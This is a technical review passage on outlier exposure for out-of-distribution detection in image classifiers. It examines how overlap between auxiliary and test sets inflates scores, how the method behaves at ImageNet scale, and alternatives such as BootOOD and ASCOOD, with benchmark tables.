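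These counts suggest that outlier pools may also contain many images of known classes. ImageNet-1K-OOD consists of 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes that are supposed not to overlap with the standard 1,000, but a third of its images show a known class. If a pool made from the rest of ImageNet-21K had the same share of such images, spread evenly over the known classes, a 1,000-class classifier's optimal confidence on images of those classes would be about 0.86. Hendrycks and colleagues used a pool of this kind in 2018, though they trained a Tiny ImageNet classifier with it, which has only 200 classes.

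Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that only people can clean a difficult test set, because a program that could do it would already have solved the detection problem. They made a set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Beside each image, they displayed the five classes a vision transformer rated most likely, as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image that showed even part of a known object, and any they were unsure about. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another manually cleaned set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K.

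Some outliers remain hard to detect even after cleaning. The detector with the best average over NINCO's classes still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known classes, often mistaking them for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it mistook for bagels.

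## What happens when the auxiliary set resembles or overlaps the test outliers?

Auxiliary images that resemble the test outliers help the classifier detect them, so its test results can overstate how well it would detect other kinds of outliers. Known-class images in the auxiliary set hurt its performance.

### Kinds of overlap

The auxiliary set and the test outliers can have several things in common:

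| What they share | Example |
|---|---|
| The same image | A CIFAR-100 test image left in 80 Million Tiny Images |
| Near-duplicates | One photograph with two different crops or colour balances |
| Classes | Bedrooms in the pool, and LSUN's bedrooms in the test |
| Source or style | Some Tiny ImageNet classes in the pool, and others in the test |
| Closeness in feature space | Images that share none of the above, but that a network represents in similar ways |

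Copies of test outliers in the auxiliary set are the worst case, because the network may memorize them. Its score then overestimates its performance even on new images from the same test dataset.

Shared classes are a less clear-cut problem. If a detector trains on bedrooms as outliers and then rejects new photographs of bedrooms, it has generalized beyond its training images, and its score is a fair estimate of how well it detects bedrooms. But the test is supposed to represent outliers that nobody thought to collect, and the score is a poor estimate of how well the detector handles those.

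When the auxiliary images and the test outliers come from the same dataset, the network can learn cues that have little to do with content, such as how the images were shrunk. In the AOE comparison, the auxiliary images came from Tiny ImageNet classes that were not among the test outliers. This probably helps explain why plain outlier exposure detected Tiny ImageNet outliers much better than CIFAR-100 outliers.

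Outlier exposure needs auxiliary images that represent unfamiliar ones, so closeness between the auxiliary set and the test outliers in feature space is not a flaw in itself. This closeness makes test results misleading only if the outliers a classifier encounters in deployment are further from the auxiliary set than the test outliers are.

### How much copies inflate a score

AUROC is an average over outliers, so the effect of copies is easy to work out. Let m be the share of test outliers that the network has memorised and always ranks below every in-distribution image, and let A be the AUROC on the rest. Then

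$$\text{measured AUROC} = m + (1-m)\,A$$

If m is 10% and A is 85%, the measured AUROC is 86.5%. Weak detectors gain the most, since the same m raises an AUROC of 60% to 64% but one of 98% only to 98.2%. Copies also exaggerate the benefit of training with the pool, because a network trained without it has not memorized them. If the network trained without the pool scores 80%, a true gain of 5 points is measured as 6.5 points.

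The effect on FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. If the detector has memorised a tenth of the test outliers, it rejects all of those, and a true FPR95 of 40% falls to 36% when in-distribution images are the positives. When outliers are the positives, the detector must still catch 95% of them. The memorised tenth counts toward that total, so the detector needs to catch 94.4% of the others instead of 95%, and the threshold hardly changes.

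Ten per cent is a pessimistic assumption for the 2018 recipe, which fine-tuned on about a million images, or 1.3% of Tiny Images. If the leftover copies of CIFAR-100 test images, five or six for each on average, were evenly spread, 6% to 7% of the test images would have a copy in the training sample. The network would usually train on that copy once, which is probably too little to memorise it. A random subset of 300,000 images would contain only about 200 of these copies, even before cleaning. Methods that select hard images would train on more of them.

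### The case for resemblance

Copies are therefore unlikely to explain much of the method's success. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that closeness in feature space does. (They are not the group behind DAL.) They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the 300,000 cleaned Tiny Images as the pool, and then repeated the experiment with YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs. These are average AUROC figures over five runs, with the maximum softmax probability as the score:

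| Test outliers | No pool | 300,000 Tiny Images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 95.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| iSUN | 94.3% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Places365 | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Average | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

Wang and colleagues take YFCC15M's lower average as a sign that the pool has to resemble the test outliers. But YFCC15M did better than the cleaned subset on Textures and Places365, and its whole shortfall comes from resized LSUN and iSUN, where it brought almost no gain. The Places365 result may involve shared classes, since the cleaned subset leaves out images of Places classes and Wang and colleagues describe no such cleaning of YFCC15M. However, the subset also leaves out LSUN classes, and it still did better than YFCC15M on resized LSUN.

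They also ran tests from open-set recognition, a neighbouring field in which the outliers are classes held out from the training dataset or one much like it. Here the choice of pool mattered far more:

| Known classes | Held-out classes | No pool | 300,000 Tiny Images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of CIFAR-10 | The rest of CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Four from CIFAR-10 | Ten from CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
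| Four from CIFAR-10 | Fifty from CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Part of Tiny ImageNet | The rest of Tiny ImageNet | 79.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

The subset from Tiny Images helped on all three CIFAR tests but not on Tiny ImageNet. A shared source may explain this, since both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, while Tiny ImageNet comes from ImageNet. If the cleaning removed all CIFAR classes from the subset, as intended, the gain cannot come from shared classes.

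Contamination could also explain part of this pattern. YFCC15M is a large, uncleaned set of Flickr photographs that must include many cats, cars and birds, so training with it would have pushed the network toward uniform predictions on some of its known classes. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Larger test sets

The next experiments used ResNet-50 networks, with either Places or YFCC15M as the pool. The known classes were the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes or, for other classifiers, species of bird and models of car and aircraft. The outliers were new classes of the same kind, in an easy and a hard group. Two further test sets, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, contain known ImageNet classes with a changed appearance: corrupted photographs in the first and drawings, sculptures and other renditions in the second. The score is the maximum logit, the largest output before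 softmax, and the figures are AUROC:

| Test images | No pool | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| New ImageNet classes, easy / hard | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| New birds, easy / hard | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| New cars, easy / hard | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
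| New aircraft, easy / hard | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |
| Published average | 82.7% | 78.9% | 71.5% |

Outlier exposure made detection worse in nearly every case. It helped only on new ImageNet classes when Places was the auxiliary set, and the gain on the hard group was half a point. Results on the easy group are difficult to interpret because Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found a known class in more than half of the images they inspected from it.

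The published averages for the two pools do not match the ten AUROCs published for each, which average 79.1% for Places and 74.0% for YFCC15M. YFCC15M is still clearly the worse pool, but by 5 points, not the 7 implied by the published averages.

Two of the ten tests, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, show known classes, so a blurred dog counts as a success only if the detector rejects it. Training a network to make uniform predictions on landscapes doesn't teach it to be less confident about a blurred dog. Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of change, which they call covariate shift, from the appearance of new classes, and they propose a measure that gives a classifier credit for classifying the blurred dog correctly. At a given threshold, an image counts as a success if the classifier accepts it and names it correctly, or rejects it when it would have named it wrongly. Averaged over all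 thresholds, the ordinary network scored 0.658 and the one trained with YFCC15M scored 0.611, so outlier exposure did worse on this measure too.

### Two ways to measure distance

To explain why the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results differ, Wang and colleagues used two measures of how far each set of test outliers lies from the pool. Both are based on the features that a trained network computes for an image.

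The first one looks for neighbours. For each test outlier, it finds the k auxiliary images with the closest features, after scaling every feature vector to length 1, and averages the distances:

$$D_{nn} = \frac{1}{k\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(z_i, a_{ij})$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of outlier i, $a_{ij}$ is that of its j-th nearest auxiliary image, and n is the number of outliers. For example, an outlier at (1, 0) has straight-line distances of 0.63, 1.41 and 2 to a pool of three images at (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With k = 2, its average distance is 1.02. The image at (−1, 0) doesn't affect this average, and adding more images like it wouldn't either.

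The other measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets as wholes. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar images, and computes

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{(similarity within outliers)} + \text{(similarity within pool)} - 2\,\text{(similarity between them)}$$

where each term is an average over pairs. If the averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.3, and it would be about zero for two samples from the same distribution. Irrelevant images in the pool do count here. The kernel is a learned one that multiplies a comparison of features by a second similarity term.

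By both measures, detection got worse on both the small and large test sets as the distance from the test outliers to the pool grew. Wang and colleagues also retrieved the nearest neighbours of individual test images from the combined labelled and auxiliary images. The neighbours were auxiliary images for the small test sets, but not consistently for the large ones.

The neighbour distance is biased towards larger pools. Adding images can reduce an outlier's distance to its nearest neighbours but cannot increase it, so a pool of 15 million images will tend to have smaller distances than one of 300,000, even though a training batch will rarely contain the few close images.

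### Does resemblance explain the success?

The correlation between distance and detection could also arise because some outliers are harder to detect than others. Outliers far from a pool of landscapes include unfamiliar birds, which are hard for a bird classifier to detect whether or not it trained with the pool. Across the ten large tests, the AUROC of the ordinary network and that of the network trained with Places have a correlation of about 0.91, calculated from the published figures. Most of the variation between test sets was therefore present without the pool. A fairer plot would show the gain over ordinary training against distance.

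The retrieved neighbours are also weak evidence because Wang and colleagues retrieved them with networks that had already trained with the pool. Such a network learns to gather the auxiliary images in one region, and an outlier that it detects well tends to fall there too, so closeness is partly a result of good detection. A network trained without the pool would give a better measurement.

Several of their other results are hard to reconcile with resemblance as the main cause. They repeated the small-scale experiment with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, apparently using the same 300,000 images, and the same six sets of test outliers. The auxiliary images therefore resembled the test outliers as much as before, yet the average AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, from 78.7% to 79.6%, compared with 5.2 for CIFAR-10. AUROC rose by about ten points on SVHN and nine on Textures, but fell by four to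 seven on iSUN and both versions of LSUN.

The training recipe also made a large difference. With the same auxiliary pool, CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the maximum logit as the score, the ResNet-18 had an average AUROC of 98.6% under the paper's own training schedule and 88.0% under the official settings for outlier exposure. On cropped LSUN, the AUROC fell from 99.0% to 76.6%. Replacing the pool with YFCC15M lowered the AUROC by about one point.

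Training on Places images did not help detect Waterbirds images as outliers, even though Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds from Places. The network trained to be unsure about Places scenes had an AUROC of 79.3% and 73.9% on the two groups of Waterbirds images, compared with 81.9% and 75.2% for the ordinary network. The bird itself may have kept the network confident.

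Wang and colleagues report one experiment in which they found no clear relation between detection and distance to the pool. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs, with YFCC15M as the pool, and used each of more than 20 datasets in turn as the source of known classes. They suggest that CLIP had already learned from YFCC15M, so training it to treat those images as outliers damaged what it had learned. This is plausible, but it means that only results from networks not already trained on the pool support the relation.

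Resemblance between the auxiliary set and the test outliers probably helps. The optimal prediction has low confidence on any image that the auxiliary set contains and the labelled data lack, and a real network learns this faster for kinds of image it sees often. However, the evidence does not support the stronger claim that an auxiliary set works only when it overlaps with the test outliers. Training on web photographs taught a house-number classifier to reject letters and emojis, and resemblance is unlikely to explain this.

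### Varying closeness on purpose

An experiment that changes only the pool avoids the problem of difficulty, since the test outliers stay the same. One is the comparison in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and generated images as pools for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The generated images come from a GAN that trained to produce pictures that look like CIFAR-100 but belong to none of its classes. To judge this, the researchers used a group of classifiers and kept images on which their predictions disagreed to a moderate degree. Generated images of this kind tend to contain patches of real objects in a jumbled order. These are the AUROC figures for a ResNet-50:

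| Pool | Tested on Tiny ImageNet | Tested on SVHN | Tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | – | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% | – |
| Generated near outliers | 84.4% | 87.0% | 81.7% |

Images made of jumbled pieces of animals and furniture look nothing like the house numbers in SVHN, yet they improved detection of SVHN by six points, three times as much as CIFAR-10 did. The jumbled images are close to the known classes, so the result is in line with the argument that Lee and colleagues made in 2017 for outliers near the edge of those classes. With a Wide ResNet, the gain on SVHN was again about six points.

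Auxiliary images that are close to the known classes are often also close to the test outliers, because near outliers are close to both. On Tiny ImageNet, the three pools rank in the order that either kind of closeness would predict.

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, take the stricter view that outliers used in training must be similar to those in the test, and that detection deteriorates drastically when they are not. Their evidence comes from classifiers with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool. The table gives AUROC for outlier exposure, for an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and for their own method, ERD:

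| Known classes | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | Ensemble | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| SVHN, digits 0–4 | SVHN, digits 5–9 | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | The other five | 82% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | The other 50 | 74% | 78% | 81% |

Outlier exposure did worse than the ensemble on two of the three tests with held-out classes. Every row uses the same auxiliary set, and only the test changes. Held-out digits are harder to tell from known digits than photographs are, so these figures cannot show that a mismatch with the auxiliary set caused the drop.

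ERD shows what is possible when the pool contains the very classes in the test. It assumes that someone running a classifier has collected a batch of unlabelled images, half of them from known classes and half from new ones, as a hospital might after a week of X-rays. The method has three steps:

1. It gives every image in the batch the same arbitrary label, such as "bird", and fine-tunes a trained classifier on the labelled data and the batch together.
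2. It stops early, when accuracy on separate labelled images is highest. Networks tend to learn wrong labels late, so by then the network says "bird" for the new classes but still names the known ones correctly.
3. It repeats this with other labels, such as "cat" and "deer", and scores a new image by how much the resulting networks disagree.

The models in the ERD ensemble agree on a photograph of a known automobile, but if ships are new, they disagree on a photograph of a ship, labelling it "bird", "cat" and "deer". On held-out classes, ERD was between 7 and 10 points better than outlier exposure, though it also uses a different network, loss and score, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the closeness of its auxiliary data to the test outliers. A simpler classifier, trained to separate the labelled images from the same unlabelled batch, reached 81%, 85% and 66% on the last three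 rows, worse than outlier exposure on two of them. Half of that batch showed known classes, and including the same kinds of outliers as the test set did not make up for this.

No such batch exists for an unforeseen outlier. ERD's main results come from new images of the same classes as those in the batch, so they don't measure detection of unforeseen outliers, which is the goal of outlier exposure.

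Țifrea and colleagues also point out that a network's pretraining data may already include the test classes, an overlap that comparing the auxiliary set with the test set would miss. Large vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K detect near outliers well when the known classes come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose subjects ImageNet covers thoroughly. When Țifrea and colleagues tested the same approach on unseen classes of clothing and house numbers and on X-rays of unfamiliar diseases, it did poorly.

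### Keeping the two apart

Researchers can design a test so that the training outliers differ in kind from the test outliers. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) did this in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using each of 158 datasets of sensor recordings and other time series in turn as the known data. Near outliers were recordings of the same type as the known data, such as heart traces from another dataset, and far outliers were recordings of a different type. The researchers trained on far outliers and tested on near ones, and vice versa.

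Plain outlier exposure failed under this rule. On near outliers, it raised FPR95 (with in-distribution data as positives) from 67.0% to 72.6% on the single-channel archive and from 62.5% to 76.1% on the multichannel one, compared with ordinary training. The paper's own method instead trains the network to tell individual auxiliary recordings apart from each other and from the known data. It improved slightly on the single-channel archive, from 12.9% to 12.6%, and from 6.1% to 4.9% on the multichannel one. The same design would carry over to images, but the failure may not, because many of these datasets are small and none contains images.

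### An audit

A researcher who wants to know how much of a result depends on overlap could work through these steps:

1. Write down where every dataset came from, including validation outliers and any pretraining data. CIFAR goes back to Tiny Images, Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet, and the backgrounds in Waterbirds to Places. Keep a record of which pool images training actually draws, since the others cannot leak anything.
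2. Search for copies. Compute features with a network that has never trained on the pool, find the nearest pool image for each test outlier, and inspect the pairs by eye, closest first, as Barz and Denzler did for the CIFAR datasets.
3. Look for shared classes, first by name and then by inspecting the pool images nearest to each test set. Names alone would miss a bedroom filed under "lamp".
4. Split the test outliers into those with a match in the pool and those without, and compute the AUROC for each group, with the ordinary network as well as the one trained on the pool. Suppose the ordinary network scores 80% on both groups and the trained one scores 100% on the matched group and 85% on the rest. The extra 15 points then probably come from the match. If the ordinary network already scores 95% on the matched group, those images are mostly just easier.
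5. Retrain after removing the copies, then the shared classes, then everything from a shared source. For each removal, train a control network on a pool that has lost the same number of random images, because a smaller pool may do worse anyway. Use several runs for each, since the differences may be only a point or two.
6. Repeat the test with near and far outliers crossed, as in the time-series study, and report every test set separately along with its gain over ordinary training.

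The fourth step needs no retraining, so anyone with the published network, the pool and an ordinary classifier for comparison can do it. It doesn't work when the whole test set comes from the same source as the pool, as with Tiny ImageNet in the AOE comparison, because there is no unmatched group. The only remedy is to use a test set from a different source.

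## Does the method hold up on larger images and many classes?

Most of the gains described so far were measured on classifiers with 10 or 100 known classes and 32×32-pixel images. The gains shrink with full-sized photographs and hundreds of classes, and in some tests they disappear.

The earliest warning came from the method's inventors. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues explain that they left outlier exposure out of a comparison on ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, because the 2018 team had been unable to get it to work there on images 224 pixels square. It had worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 pixels square. Dan Hendrycks is the first author of both papers, so the report is first-hand, but it is only one sentence long and omits figures, the pool of auxiliary images and the test outliers.

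ImageNet-1K has five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet, and its images have 12 times as many pixels, so either difference could have caused the failure. A few hundred classes alone don't make the method fail, since it greatly improved the 2018 classifier for the 365 scene categories of Places365. The test outliers may also have been unusually hard. The paper introduces ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently misclassify them, and the three other detection methods tested on it barely helped either. One of these, which trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, left a ResNet-50's AUPR unchanged at 16.2%.

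### The OpenOOD benchmark

In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure under one protocol with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 as the known classes. ImageNet-200 has 200 classes and full-sized images. For each dataset, they trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs and averaged three runs.

The near outliers for ImageNet-200 are the hand-checked set NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K. The far outliers are iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues divided the sets by how well detectors did on each, because ImageNet's classes are too varied to define "near" by meaning.

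Zhang and colleagues require that no class in the auxiliary set appear among the test outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, they started from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that Tiny ImageNet leaves out, since Tiny ImageNet is one of the test sets. They then used WordNet to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR's, and the remaining 597 form the auxiliary set, TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, the auxiliary set is the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, and they say the overlap had turned detection into an ordinary classification problem without anyone noticing.

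The rule applies to class names, so the images can still overlap. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found one of the 1,000 standard classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they inspected. If those images are spread evenly over the classes, about a third of SSB-hard shows a class from the ImageNet-200 pool, which would help outlier exposure. Another 8% or so shows a class the classifier was trained on, which would lower any good detector's score. NINCO avoids both problems because its creators excluded all 1,000 classes.

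The table gives AUROC. Score-only methods leave the ordinary network as it is and change only how the detector computes its score.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training, maximum probability | Best score-only method | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
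| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 93.9% | 89.0% |

On near outliers, outlier exposure gained 6.8 points over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, but only 1.5 on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200's far outliers, it scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary training, a drop several times the variation between runs. The score-only column somewhat overstates what any single method achieves, because it shows the best of 20 methods on each test, and the best method was different each time. The best on ImageNet-200's far outliers was ASH, which discards most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score.

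UDG, which sorts the auxiliary images by clustering, did much worse on ImageNet-200 than ordinary training. Its AUROC was 74.3% on near outliers and 82.1% on far ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that auxiliary images help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. They attribute the large near-outlier gain on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. Consistent with this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that training a CIFAR-10 classifier with TIN-597 improved detection on most test sets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. The ImageNet-200 result fits less well, because the gain on near outliers was small even though the auxiliary pool and SSB-hard both come from ImageNet and may share subjects.

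Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K. They explain that training images that don't overlap with the test outliers are hard to find, and that no method of this kind had succeeded on that dataset. When all 1,000 classes are known, the obvious source of training outliers is the rest of ImageNet-21K, but the SSB-hard test outliers come from there too. The missing result therefore doesn't show that outlier exposure fails at this scale.

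Others have since trained on 1,000 classes and got poor results with the plain method. Wang and colleagues, who used Places and YFCC15M as pools of auxiliary images, concluded from their experiments that outlier exposure struggles at scale. In the 2026 RecOE experiments, plain outlier exposure performed far worse than RecOE on ImageNet.

The methods with the best results on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD don't train on outliers. ASH on an ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. Combining it with AugMix, which trains the network on randomly distorted copies of the labelled images, raised the AUROC on near outliers to 82.2%. Outlier exposure still has a practical advantage, because the maximum probability takes almost no computation. Zhang and colleagues list ASH among the methods that can slow detection by orders of magnitude.

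### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the more classes a network knows, the more likely an unfamiliar object is to resemble one of them. OpenOOD's two ImageNet benchmarks use the same test outliers, so comparing them gives a rough test of this. With the maximum probability as the score and no auxiliary set, AUROC on near outliers was 83.3% with 200 known classes and 76.0% with 1,000, even though the second classifier was a larger network. On far outliers it fell from 90.1% to 85.2%. With ASH, AUROC also fell on near outliers, from 82.4% to 78.2%, but it rose on far outliers, from 93.9% to 95.7%.

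Crowding therefore seems to make near outliers harder to detect. But these networks were trained without a pool, so the comparison doesn't show that outlier exposure helps less when there are more classes. The CIFAR results suggest it doesn't, since the gain on near outliers was slightly larger with 100 classes than with ten.

A second possibility is that any pool covers a smaller share of the outliers a large classifier may meet. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that external pools often fail to represent the outliers at test time, but they do not test this. Poor coverage would explain why a pool of ImageNet objects did not help detect plants and textures. It explains the near outliers less well, because the ImageNet-200 pool has about a million images, and its 800 classes come from the same source as the known classes and SSB-hard. Pool size can't be the whole answer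 either, because the 15 million Flickr photographs in YFCC15M worked worse than Places with ImageNet classifiers. A direct test would keep the known classes and the test outliers fixed and gradually add classes to the pool. Neither OpenOOD nor BootOOD includes such a test.

The uniform target might also be harder to fit over many classes. The logits give only partial support for this. In a ten-class network, a favoured logit of 5, with the others at 0, gives a confidence of 0.943. With 1,000 classes the same logit gives only 0.13, and it takes a logit of 9.7 to reach 0.943. At that point, the derivatives of the penalty are:

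| Number of classes | Favoured logit | Derivative for the favoured logit | Derivative for each other logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.843 | −0.094 |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 0.942 | −0.0009 |

With 1,000 classes, the penalty pushes against an overconfident prediction at least as strongly as it does with fewer classes. An outlier's confidence is also low even when its largest logit exceeds the others by 5, so its logits don't have to be exactly equal. But the network must now keep gaps of nearly 10 on images of the known classes, while the penalty falls almost entirely on the one favoured logit. If an outlier looks like a beagle, lowering its beagle logit probably lowers the logit for real beagles too, since both depend on the same weights.

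Tamang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared uniform targets with the energy margin, which does not require the gaps between logits to shrink. The two were almost equal on CIFAR-10, uniform targets did better on CIFAR-100, and the energy margin did better on the shrunken ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The ImageNet result would fit the idea that uniform targets work less well as the number of classes grows, but the CIFAR-100 result goes against it, and the datasets differ in more than their number of classes.

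Some of the decline may have nothing to do with training on outliers. Rotation prediction, which uses no outliers, beat every score-only method on CIFAR-10's near outliers with an AUROC of 92.7%, but on ImageNet-200 its AUROC was 81.6%, below that of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that change the training generally lose their lead over score-only methods on larger datasets. They suggest, but did not test, that these methods may need larger models or longer training. If they are right, the ImageNet-200 results understate what outlier exposure could do with more computation.

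Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning images of known classes in the auxiliary pool. A thousand everyday classes cover much of what people photograph, so an uncleaned pool will contain images from many of them. On CIFAR, adding the same share of known-class images hurt the 100-class classifier more than the 10-class one. Contamination can't explain much of the ImageNet-200 result, because the pool's classes were chosen not to overlap with the known ones, but it could matter for YFCC15M.

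### Diseased apple leaves

A classifier with large images and few classes helps to separate the effect of image size from that of class count. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) provides one. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy", at 224 pixels square. The auxiliary set was only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, and the figures are AUROC:

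| Training | Auxiliary images | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum probability | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Independent yes-or-no outputs | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Uniform targets | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margin | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Outlier exposure clearly works on large images here, with a tiny pool of outliers, but it is not the best use of that pool. On flowers it barely improves on a network trained without outliers. Replacing softmax with five independent outputs accounts for nearly all of the gain. Those outputs had a lower FPR95 on flowers, 74.5% against 84.7% for outlier exposure.

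Shah treats the reject class's near-perfect scores as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it has labelled outliers from the start. But outlier exposure and the energy margin used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The reject-class network started from the ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. In theory, a reject class and uniform targets learn the same information, so a gap this large probably comes from the difference in training.

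Shah tried training from scratch with uniform targets, as the 2018 paper recommends, but it did not converge reliably with about 10,000 labelled images. A high learning rate with a heavy penalty made the network give uniform predictions on the leaves as well. Fine-tuning needed a lower learning rate and a warm-up period of ordinary classification.

WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture, here about equal numbers of leaves and ImageNet-O images. It reached 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers, where it did no better than the independent outputs. In early runs, one of its penalty weights grew without limit and validation accuracy fell by 20%, until Shah capped the weight.

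Shah reports no measure of variation between runs for these figures and made only small searches over settings. The ordinary classifier's AUROC on flowers is also uncertain, because it is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the text. The two add up to almost 100%, so one of them probably has the ranking reversed. Either way, the ordinary classifier was nearly useless at rejecting flowers.

### Doing without the pool

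Closely related classes are a harder test, because the outliers are often members of the same family. Regmi's *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* trains on 90 kinds of aircraft and on 150 car models, and holds out ten kinds of aircraft and 46 car models as outliers. Two further tests have only two known classes each, and their outliers share the background or other incidental features of the known images. In Waterbirds, for example, the classes are waterbirds, mostly pasted onto water backgrounds, and landbirds, mostly pasted onto land. All the networks started from ImageNet weights.

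Regmi's method, ASCOOD, keeps the uniform penalty but makes its outliers from the labelled images. It computes how each pixel affects the logit of the correct class, and then changes the most influential pixels strongly in the direction that raises that logit. The object becomes unrecognisable, the background survives, and the network tends to be more confident than before. ASCOOD also rescales the features of each image to a fixed mean and spread. The figures are again AUROC:

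| Known classes | Ordinary, maximum probability | Best score-only method | Outlier exposure with real images | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 80.5% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 87.1% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds | 77.2% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 82.5% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 86.5% |

Real outliers helped a great deal on Waterbirds, where the pool consisted of car photographs, and a little on aircraft. They made no clear difference on cars, given a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and made results much worse on faces. A well-chosen score on an ordinary network beat outlier exposure on three of the four tests, although choosing that score again requires knowing the test results. MixOE, which blends pool images with labelled ones, helped on cars, where it reached 90.2%, but helped hardly more than outlier exposure on aircraft.

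One of Regmi's ablations suggests that the pool of outlier images limits these results more than the uniform target does. Without feature rescaling, applying the uniform penalty to synthetic outliers gave an AUROC of 88.7% on aircraft and 90.2% on cars, compared with 82.9% and 85.6% for real outliers. Rescaling added only one or two points. These results support the old argument for using outliers near the edge of the known classes, since a damaged picture of a known aircraft is closer to an unfamiliar aircraft than an unrelated photograph is.

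BootOOD makes its outliers from features alone. It mixes the features of two images from different classes and trains the network to give the mixtures a smaller length than real features. Under the OpenOOD protocol, its AUROC on near outliers was 92.4% on CIFAR-10, 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure reached 94.8%, 88.3% and 84.8% in OpenOOD's own tests, so using real outlier images gave a lead of about five points on CIFAR-100 but less than one on ImageNet-200.

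The paper also claims that BootOOD beats outlier exposure on CIFAR-100's near outliers, which contradicts OpenOOD's figures. Its lead over ordinary training on ImageNet-200 was under a point, so BootOOD and outlier exposure are close there mainly because neither improves much on ordinary training.

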